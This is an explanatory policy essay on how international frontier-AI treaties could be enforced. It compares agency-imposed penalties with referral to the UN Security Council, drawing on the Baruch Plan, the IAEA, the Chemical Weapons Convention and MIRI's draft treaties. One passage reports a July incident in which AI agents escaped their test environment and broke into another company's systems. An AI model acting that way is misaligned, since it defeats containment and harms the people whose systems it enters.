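# Enforcing international AI rules: penalties by an oversight agency or referral to political bodies

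## From a detected breach to a penalty: who decides what

States that agree to limit a dangerous technology usually also agree on some way to check one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the checking for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical weapons. In both cases, parties declare what they hold, inspectors visit, and a board of member states discusses the results. An agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would need a similar verification agency and a rule for what happens when it detects a breach. The agency could impose a penalty itself, which is a direct sanction. Or it could report the case to a body of government representatives, most often the UN Security Council, and leave the response to them, which is a referral. No international body had enforcement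 power over frontier AI in autumn 2026, so most of the evidence on this choice comes from older regimes.

The problem of how to respond to a detected breach is older than AI. In January 1961, while American, British and Soviet negotiators in Geneva were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, Fred Charles Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Iklé accepted that detection mattered, but argued that a government considering cheating would also weigh what it stood to lose if caught, and that good detection would not stop it if it expected the others to do nothing. He also thought democracies would find it hard to respond, because the evidence may be ambiguous, rearming costs money, and governments do not like to announce that an agreement they praised has failed.

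Iklé's reasoning can be written as an inequality, though the symbols here are not his. Let *G* be the gain from a breach, *p* the chance of detection, *q* the chance that detection leads to a response, and *L* the loss the response causes. The breach is not worthwhile when *p × q × L* is larger than *G*. Suppose that *L* is five times *G*, detection is 90% likely, and a response to a detected breach is only 10% likely. The expected loss is then 0.45 *G*, so the breach is worthwhile. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 0.5 *G*. Raising the chance of a response to 30%, with detection still at 90%, would raise it to 1.35 *G*, and the breach would no longer be worthwhile.

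Detecting German rearmament took no effort, because Hitler himself announced the return of conscription in March 1935, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. The Council of the League of Nations condemned the step in April, but in June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet of 35% of British tonnage.

Iklé's argument covers deliberate breaches by someone who weighs the consequences. It is less useful when a company loses control of a system or misjudges the size of a training run, because nobody chose the breach and the threat of a penalty could not have prevented it. In those cases, the response has to stop the activity and repair the damage, and its speed may matter more than its severity.

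### Five steps and three deciders

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (an illustrative figure) without the agency's approval, and a company in a member state carries one out without it. There are five steps between that training run and any consequence.

Enforcement has five steps. The first is detection: the agency's staff notice that a data centre has drawn more power, or that its chips have logged more work, than the company declared. This is evidence of a breach, but it may have an innocent explanation, such as the operator running several smaller jobs side by side or using the chips to serve customers with a finished model. The second step is therefore a finding of non-compliance, a formal decision that the party has broken its obligations. Whoever makes the finding must settle the facts and also points of law, such as whether two linked runs count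 as one and whether the state answers for what a private company did. The third step is to choose a remedy, from a request for correction to a penalty. The fourth is to carry it out, which takes someone who can switch off machines, freeze an account or hold back a shipment of chips. The fifth is review, in which the party contests the finding or shows that it has put things right, and someone decides whether the remedy stays in force.

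Three bodies could make these decisions. The secretariat is the agency's permanent expert staff, including its inspectors and director-general. The governing board is the group of member states that votes on the agency's business. An outside political organ, such as the UN Security Council or General Assembly, also consists of government representatives, but it handles many other matters and decides at its discretion. The table gives an example of what each body could do at each step.

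| Step | Secretariat | Governing board | Outside political organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inspectors compare meters and logs with the declaration | The board orders a special inspection | The organ sends its own investigators |
| Finding | The director-general declares that the run exceeded the limit | Member states vote on whether a breach occurred | The organ makes its own determination |
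| Choice of remedy | The director-general issues a temporary stop order | The board suspends votes or benefits | The organ adopts sanctions |
| Carrying out | Inspectors seal equipment, if the host state lets them in | The board instructs parties to act under their national laws | UN members apply the sanctions at home |
| Review | A separate team repeats the measurement | The board hears the party and lifts the measure | The organ votes to end the sanctions |

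Each row is therefore a separate choice between direct enforcement and referral, and a design can mix the two. A treaty could let the director-general halt a run for thirty days, leave the finding to the board, and send only the choice of heavier sanctions to the Security Council. The IAEA already combines them, as its inspectors gather the evidence and its board makes the finding before the case goes to the Council. A proposal for an "agency with teeth" leaves most of these choices open unless it specifies who decides in each row.

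The outcome also depends on how the agency's board votes. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as one of the questions designers still have to settle. Under strict consensus, the accused state can block a finding against itself, and the case may never reach an outside body. Majority voting removes that veto, but a state that loses the vote may refuse to comply or leave the treaty.

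### Remedies against companies and against states

A remedy can fall on the company that ran the training or on the state that should have prevented it.

The lightest binding measure against a company is a stop order, an instruction to halt a particular activity while the case is examined. It suits a training run that is still under way. Once the run has finished, the remedy has to deal with the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model), which the company can copy. A fine comes after the violation, and a company that expects very large profits from a model can treat a small one as a business expense. Revoking a licence goes further because it also prevents future runs, but it is possible only if companies need a licence. All of these measures normally depend on a national authority, because an international agency has no police. If a company ignores a fine, somebody must take it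 to a court that can seize its assets. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that only a few AI companies and the governments of the countries where they are based are in a position to slow things down.

Some critics prefer the existing national route. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could already enforce European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible conduct. This approach would reach companies under those two jurisdictions, but it does not address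 a government that wants the forbidden run to go ahead.

The agency itself can penalise a state mostly by suspending its vote on the board or cutting off benefits such as technical help, shared safety research or access to computing power. The effect depends on how much the state needs the benefit, and the states with the strongest AI industries would probably need it least. Trade restrictions, such as other parties refusing to sell the state advanced chips or buy its AI services, are stronger, but governments would have to impose them and the agency could at most recommend or authorise them. UN sanctions go further because they oblige every UN member to take part. The most severe measure is armed force, which for AI might mean an attack on a data centre.

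### The law that governs the response

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty generally creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. A country that stays outside an AI agreement therefore does not breach it when a company there trains a model above the limit, and the agency has no authority over that country. Companies are not parties to the agreement either, and are usually bound through the law of the country where they operate.

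The Security Council can bind states that have not joined a particular treaty, because almost every state has joined the UN Charter and agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Before using its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A broken AI treaty does not meet that test by itself. Even after the agency had found that the run exceeded the limit, the Council would therefore have to decide separately whether the situation endangers international peace.

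If the Council makes that determination, Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force, including the partial or complete interruption of economic relations and communications. Article 42 lets it use force if it considers that such measures would be inadequate or have proved so. The Council has no army and in practice authorises willing states to act. Under Article 40, it may also issue something close to a stop order by calling on the parties to comply with provisional measures before it decides on heavier ones.

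Article 27 sets the Council's voting rules. A procedural decision needs the votes of any nine of the fifteen members. Every other decision needs nine votes and the concurrence of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the five can therefore veto such a decision by voting against it, though by long practice an abstention does not block it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement, but not from decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. This matters for AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members. The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only recommend sanctions, and its members are free to ignore the recommendation.

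States may also respond without the Council. International law allows an injured state to answer a breach with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade commitment it owes the violator. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the limits in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must normally first call on the violator to comply. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the breach ends. The Commission's commentary treats disarmament obligations as a special type in which each party's restraint depends on everyone else's, so a breach can injure all the parties. A cap on training runs would plausibly belong to that type, in which case any party could take countermeasures. If no treaty obliges a state to sell chips or share research, it can stop doing so without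 having to justify this as a countermeasure.

### Where AI stood in the autumn of 2026

The most prominent proposal for an international AI institution in 2026 contained no penalties. On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal at the UN in New York. Its official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also calls on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

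Of the five steps, the proposal covers detection and perhaps the finding, and then provides for a meeting. The meeting is triggered when a model crosses a capability threshold, which can happen without any breach of the rules. The states that meet could agree on a response, but the text gives the institution no remedy to apply and names no body to which it should refer a violator. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison holds for standards and verification, but the IAEA can also refer cases to the Security Council, and the Call provides no equivalent. The Call is also not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and that governments would still have to negotiate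 both.

The official launch list has 22 names, and *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts them as 22 leaders from 20 countries. They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council is on the list. It stayed open, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission. The appeal began without the United States and China, whose companies such an institution would most need to inspect. The US government has rejected international oversight of AI.

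UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched and repeated its three functions (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). An earlier appeal by AI experts for international "red lines" had asked for slightly more. According to Gizmodo, its three pillars were a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body appointed by the parties "to oversee implementation". This oversight might or might not include penalties, as the experts left the details to governments.

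Two days after the launch, on 23 September, the Security Council took up the subject in a session convened by France, which held the presidency that month. The briefers were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The immediate background was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, with about 17,600 recorded actions over five days. Bengio told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent" and called for the licensing of frontier AI. A licence would at least give a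 regulator something to revoke. The session was a hearing, and to impose anything on a state the Council would still have to make a determination under Article 39 and adopt a resolution that survives the veto.

The UN's two standing bodies on AI have no enforcement role either. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025, the scientific panel to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both, told Stokel-Walker that the calls from industry were unlikely to make a material difference at the UN in the short run. The next chance to give the two bodies "more teeth" is their review in 2027 or 2028, and even then he had in mind work on norms and principles. Guterres will have left office by then, and in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg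 and colleagues (2026) regard continuing his AI initiatives as a key task for his successor.

The Finnish-Norwegian initiative gained support during the autumn but did not move towards penalties. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting, which Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates to 28 October. Experts from interested states are now due to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

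On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, issued a second appeal, published by the Élysée as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This time companies also signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms for their models, but the French group CeSIA objected that the text lacked means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) supports that objection, noting that the French communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The shutdown promise is still relevant to enforcement, because an order to stop a model has little effect if nobody can interrupt it, but no international body yet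 had the right to issue such an order.

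## The case for an agency that imposes penalties itself

Several proposals for an AI treaty would let an international agency order a shutdown itself, without asking an outside body first.

A stop order has to come while the forbidden training run is still going on, because no later penalty will reach every copy of the finished weights. The agency's inspectors, already in the data centre, could give the order the same day, while ambassadors would need time to hear the evidence and consult their capitals. Inspectors would sometimes halt a lawful run by mistake, but that may be much less harmful than letting a forbidden one finish. Let *C* be the cost of halting a lawful run for thirty days, *H* the harm from letting a forbidden one finish, and *P* the probability that the run is forbidden. Halting is the better choice when *P × H* is larger than *(1 − P) × C*, or when *P* is above *C / (C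 + H)*. If the harm is twenty times the cost, a probability of about 5% is enough. Confiscating the hardware would require a much higher probability, since a mistaken confiscation costs far more than a month's delay. The need to act quickly therefore supports temporary orders more strongly than severe, permanent penalties.

Deterrence depends on what a violator expects before the breach. In the inequality drawn from Iklé, *q* was the chance that detection leads to a response. Referral makes *q* depend on three votes. The agency's board must send the case on, and the Security Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace and then agree on sanctions. If each vote independently has a 60% chance of success, *q* is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. With a 90% chance of detection and a loss five times the gain *G*, the expected loss is 0.97 *G*, so the violator still expects a slight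 net gain. If the treaty fixed the penalty and only the board's vote remained, the same penalty would produce an expected loss of 2.7 *G*.

A government with a veto in the political body, or with an ally that has one, can predict that sanctions against it will not pass. Referral therefore threatens only states without that protection, and few of them have the largest data centres.

### The argument over atomic energy in 1946

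Governments first argued over this question in 1946. In January, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson, his under-secretary. Five consultants did most of its work, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. In March, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

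*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, argued that no system of inspection would by itself give reasonable security, because a country could run a reactor for electricity and divert the plutonium. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and operate all the dangerous plants, leaving safer activities to nations and private firms.

The consultants' plan listed no penalties and relied on warning time for security. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, but it could not defend them against their host countries, and any UN guard would be little more than a token. According to the chapter on organisation in Atomic Archive's copy, a government that seized a plant would give everyone an unmistakable danger signal, and would then need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war. Other countries would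 have similar plants on their own soil and could take countermeasures, alone or together. The consultants thought the Security Council might oversee the Authority, but only in roughly the way a parliamentary committee checks a budget.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, thought this was not enough. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept the international Authority but added punishment. The treaty should fix penalties in advance for five acts:

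- illegal possession or use of an atomic bomb
- illegal possession or separation of material fit for a bomb
- seizure of a plant belonging to the Authority or licensed by it
- wilful interference with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without the Authority's licence or contrary to it

He also suggested that individuals could be liable, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. He challenged the UN Charter, under which any of the five great powers could block a punishment, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He limited this demand to atomic energy.

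Baruch and the consultants nearly agreed on how long other countries would have to respond. He thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants thought a year gave others substantial time to arm or act, while Baruch thought it was too short for "extended discussion". So they disagreed about how governments would use a year, which a better technical estimate could not have settled.

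Baruch also argued that certain punishment would reassure the states that keep the agreement. A country would not give up a winning weapon, he said, without "more than words to reassure it". The United States, the obvious case, offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system, including the punishments, was in operation. The same reasoning applies to a state with a lead in AI, which gives up a good deal when it accepts a limit and will want to know that rivals cannot break it without serious consequences.

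The speech left open who would punish violators. Punishment might have meant an embargo for a small country, but for the Soviet Union it could hardly have meant anything but war. Acheson, who had disliked the punishment clause from the start, wrote in his memoir *Present at the Creation* (1969) that Moscow could only read it as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat of war.

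Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded on 19 June by proposing a different treaty. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing ones. Only the United States had any then. Each state would punish violations under its own criminal law. Gromyko also rejected the attack on the veto. He argued that the unanimity of the great powers was a founding principle of the Security Council, and that a separate authority able to punish a permanent member would override the Council in matters the Charter had given it. The argument was self-interested, since the Soviet Union expected to be in the minority, but it fairly described what Baruch wanted.

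Other delegates had doubts too. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, they received the speech warmly and then told each other in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

By December the commission's majority had turned the plan into findings and recommendations. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the findings called for an international agency to manage the crucial plants itself, and for a treaty that specified violations and ruled out a veto for wilful violators. The fuller wording, in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, bars any government from using a veto to obstruct the agency's inspections and requires the agency to report serious violations at once to the parties, the General Assembly and the Security Council. So even in the best-known plan for punishment without a veto, the agency would not have punished a state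 on its own authority. It would have controlled the plants and reported violations, and governments would have carried out measures they had agreed on beforehand.

The commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the vote to 31 December, the day the report went to the Security Council.) The Soviet abstention was enough to stop the plan, since a control system without the Soviet Union had no purpose. Talks continued until the commission reported a deadlock in May 1948. In June the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that November, but its endorsement was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

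The veto clause was not the only obstacle to the Baruch Plan. The two governments also disagreed about sequence: Washington wanted controls before disarmament, and Moscow wanted disarmament first. The Soviet papers described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, so a softer clause might have failed as well. Still, the episode shows that a state can refuse to join a system that would take away its veto, and that the system's designers then need that state's consent to the provision it likes least.

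### Two drafts for superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, by which it means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It has drafted two agreements that give an international body binding powers. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, went online in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft is meant as an illustration and says its writers are not well versed in international law. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the revised version without changing its structure.

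Both prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require advance reporting of runs above 10²². They differ most in who decides. The September treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council, and the other ten are filled by regional elections. Each member has one vote. A simple majority approves inspections and most other decisions, but a two-thirds majority is needed to appoint or recall the director-general or to exempt activities such as medical research from the limits. No member has a veto, so eight votes could establish a violation by the United States or China. Because the quorum is ten, the elected members could meet even if all five permanent members stayed away.

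In the November agreement, the Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China. It can admit others, but all its active decisions require consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, as the secretariat is now called. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies and that a small council can change the rules quickly. But the voting article makes no exception for an accused member, so if the United States suspects China, the Council can find a violation only with China's agreement. Baruch's objection to the Charter therefore applies fully to this draft.

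The veto can also work against a violator, however. Under Article IV of the November agreement, a run above 10²² operations may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Under the September treaty, a run is approved automatically if the agency neither objects nor asks for more time within thirty days. So the November draft is weaker at punishing a breach by one of the two powers but stronger at preventing a declared run that one of them distrusts.

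#### What the bodies may order

The secretariat has the quickest powers. In both drafts it can order a pause in a monitored training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, even if the company has not breached any rule. Where inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing, the chips must be switched off. The director-general can also change the limits on computing power at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

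These powers resemble licensing more than criminal prosecution. The agency can withhold permission without proving wrongdoing, and an operator that cannot show its chips are being used lawfully must turn them off. This avoids much of the delay that supporters of direct enforcement complain about.

Actual violations fall under Article XI, which is almost the same in both drafts. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can take it to the Executive Council and ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must then give access within 24 hours. If the vote is immediate, inspectors could enter about six days after the first complaint. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for governments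 to wait for a ruling before acting alone.

Once the Council has found a violation, it may order additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities and require the state to give up AI hardware. It may also "call for sanctions" and recommend what the drafts term Protective Actions, both of which are requests to governments. The list of measures is open-ended but does not mention fines or loss of voting rights. Under the September treaty, an agency in each country handles penalties for researchers who break the rules.

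#### When the case leaves the agency

Neither draft requires cases to go through the Security Council. In their commentary on Article XI, Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its council to bring serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and say their own council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". Article XII gives individual states a second route through Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states must first try other measures, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

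A state can take a Protective Action without the Executive Council's permission if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not the target has joined the agreement. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. In the November version, that review would need consensus too, so the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike.

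This is the legally weakest part of the drafts. They rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not obviously an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed how early a state may act against an expected one. Although the parties can promise not to retaliate against each other for measured actions, they cannot waive the Charter's ban on force on behalf of a country that never signed the treaty. Under Article 103, the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

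The drafts combine direct enforcement with referral, depending on what is being ordered. The agency or council decides directly about chips, data centres and training runs, while governments and the UN decide about trade, money and force. Some such division is hard to avoid, because an agency can send inspectors into a data centre but has no customs service, banks or army.

### Other proposals with binding powers

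Other proposals divide the powers differently. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an international commission to set limits on computing power, a joint laboratory for research above those limits, and a tribunal. Separating the tribunal from the commission addresses a complaint against Baruch's plan and both MIRI drafts, that those who judge a breach may be political rivals of the accused state. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposes that a single international institution develop the most advanced AI and that its members forbid such work everywhere else.

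*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing AI standards through trade restrictions. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation meets its standards. Participating states would ban imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries AI chips. The organisation would not impose fines, but withholding a certificate would have large economic effects if the participating markets were large enough, and nobody would have to vote on sanctions each time.

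| Proposal | Who decides | What the agency controls directly | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch, with the commission's 1946 revisions | Judicial or other processes under the treaty, without a veto | Dangerous plants and licences | States carry out the agreed punishments |
| International Superintelligence Agency, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Majority of a council of fifteen | Pauses, chip shutdowns, surrender of hardware | Sanctions, UN action, force |
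| US–China coalition, in Scher and colleagues | Consensus of the two members | The same, subject to either member's veto | Sanctions, UN action, force |
| ControlAI | Commission, with a tribunal | Limits on computing power, a joint laboratory | National enforcement |
| Trager and colleagues | Certifying organisation | A country's certificate | Trade bans by participating states |

In every row, someone outside the agency has to act before a state that refuses to comply suffers a serious loss.

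### Who carries out the order

The main difficulty for this position is that ordering a government to surrender chips does not ensure that it will. If the government controlling the site refuses, inspectors can report the refusal and the council can call for sanctions, but enforcement still depends on other governments. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described available measures ranging from closer monitoring to sanctions, visa bans, frozen assets and, as a last resort, the destruction of infrastructure. His example for the middle of that range was North Korea, which is sanctioned under Security Council resolutions. He showed a map of countries that had violated those sanctions, though he thought compliance was considerable. He also named political will as the first thing his own proposal lacked.

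Supporters can reply that most orders would not involve a defiant government. A company might exceed the limit in a country that wants to keep its promises. Both MIRI drafts oblige each party to prevent forbidden runs in its jurisdiction, so with an order from the agency, the national regulator would know what to do and would not have to argue with a powerful company over whether a breach had occurred. I think this is the strongest practical case for direct powers, but it depends on the host government's cooperation and covers only breaches by companies, which are less dangerous than defiance by governments.

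If a government intends to defy the agency, an order still makes that intention visible. Refusing to stop a training run after a lawful order has fewer innocent explanations than the run itself, and other states can respond to the refusal without first settling the technical dispute. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants expected the seizure of a plant to have the same effect. Atomic Archive's copy of their section on the transition calls a seizure a clear signal of warlike intent that would leave other nations free to take counter-actions. Such a signal is useful only if other states have time to respond, and the consultants were counting on a year.

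A more ambitious answer is to arrange the means of enforcement before any dispute. Both MIRI drafts require countries to gather their larger chip clusters in declared facilities, partly so that others can disable them if necessary. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options that they left out of the text. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. Chips could need periodic approval from several countries to keep working, so a state that left the agreement would lose the use of them. Key facilities could also be located in third countries, which could confiscate them.

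Such devices would let an agency enforce some of its own orders, but they do not yet work well enough. In his talk, Scher described major security problems with using current chips to enforce rules against their owners, because a state that possesses the hardware can tamper with it. There is also a political problem, because a switch that can stop a forbidden training run can stop a hospital's or an army's AI system too. Each government would have to trust that its rival would never use the switch for anything except stopping forbidden runs.

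## The case for referring breaches to the Security Council or a similar body

Supporters of referral argue that a government may let a foreign agency's inspectors in even if it would never give the agency the power to shut down its data centres. They would have inspectors establish the facts and governments decide on penalties, which is roughly how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already work.

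### Why inspectors should not punish

Inspectors learn much from the people they inspect, who hand over logs, explain odd readings and sometimes admit mistakes nobody else has noticed. Suppose a company discovers that two linked training runs together exceeded the limit. Concealing this would cost it 10 million dollars if inspectors found out, and there is a 20% chance they would, so the expected cost of concealment is 2 million. The company does better to confess if the agency only demands a correction costing 1 million, but not if the agency adds a fine of 5 million. The United States applied similar reasoning to aviation in 1976, when NASA began collecting pilots' reports of their own errors. Pilots had less to fear from NASA than from the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences.

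Separating inspection from punishment protects access best in ordinary cases, such as honest errors, and much less in the worst ones. A government with a secret project will not confide in inspectors whatever their powers, and it can shut them out even if they punish nobody. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements and their lessons for AI, describes how Russia halted inspections in August 2022 under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty's joint commission decided only by consensus, so it could not have penalised Russia. Referral can also lead governments to restrict access, since they know that an inspector's report may be the first step towards sanctions. Iran ended the wider inspections it had accepted voluntarily within days of the IAEA Board's vote in February 2006 to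 report it to the Security Council.

Referral may also protect the inspectors' findings. If the official who reads the power meters must also decide on an embargo, worry about the embargo can affect how she reads them. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes a division of labour meant to prevent this. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the convention's negotiators and then spent thirteen years in the OPCW's secretariat, writes that the secretariat supplies verified facts and relates them to the specific suspicion, while the member states make the legal and political judgement. For this to work, the inspectors must take no instructions from any government and must use scientifically sound methods.

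The same independence makes the staff a poor choice to decide penalties against states. Under an embargo on chips, exporters would lose sales and the target might retaliate. Against a nuclear power, an embargo could start a military crisis. Ministers who order an embargo have to defend it in parliament, and voters can remove them. A director-general who has promised to ignore every government's wishes doesn't answer to voters, command an army, or bear the consequences. Supporters of referral conclude that penalties against a state are foreign policy, which governments should decide.

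Unlike an agency, the Council can also bind countries outside the AI agreement. It has used this power to make general rules as well as to punish. Resolution 1540 (2004), which Trapp counts among the instruments that complement the chemical treaty, required all states to adopt laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to stop unlicensed training runs on its territory. Only the Council can authorise force against a state that has not attacked anyone, so even an agency with strong penalties would need the Council for the gravest cases.

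Finally, states join agencies with limited powers. Wasil and colleagues count 178 members in the IAEA and 193 in the OPCW. The Soviet Union, which had refused Baruch's plan for punishment without a veto, became a founding member of the IAEA in 1957. The IAEA left sanctions and force to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and its Statute required "due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Weak penalties may not be why states joined, since both organisations also offer technical help and the chemical treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. But no agency with strong direct penalties over a weapons technology has had comparable membership.

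### The procedures in three treaties

#### The IAEA Statute

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. According to *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, which divides the process into steps, the last three steps can happen in sequence or at the same time. The Board can therefore give a state some time to correct its conduct before reporting it to the UN bodies.

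The Board must report any breach it finds, but a majority that wants to avoid a confrontation can put off the finding. VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

The IAEA's Statute gives it only modest measures to use against a state, so Wasil and colleagues are nearly right that it has no authority to take action directly. If a state does not fully correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend assistance to it from the agency or another member, and may call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may suspend the rights and privileges of a member that has persistently violated the Statute or its agreements.

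These measures made more sense in 1956 than they do now. The Statute's drafters expected the agency to broker nuclear fuel and equipment, and Article XII.C refers to the violator as the "recipient State". A country that depends on the agency's supplies has something to lose, but one that has built its own enrichment plant loses very little, as would one that designs its own chips and trains its own models.

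#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more stages of enforcement. Its Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, first asks the state to correct the problem by a set date. Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out what follows. If the state misses the date, the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members sit, may restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges under the treaty until it complies, but only on the Executive Council's recommendation. If forbidden activities could seriously damage the purpose of the treaty, the Conference may recommend collective measures to its members, though Trapp notes that these cannot include force. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must bring the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Executive Council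 can also go to them directly.

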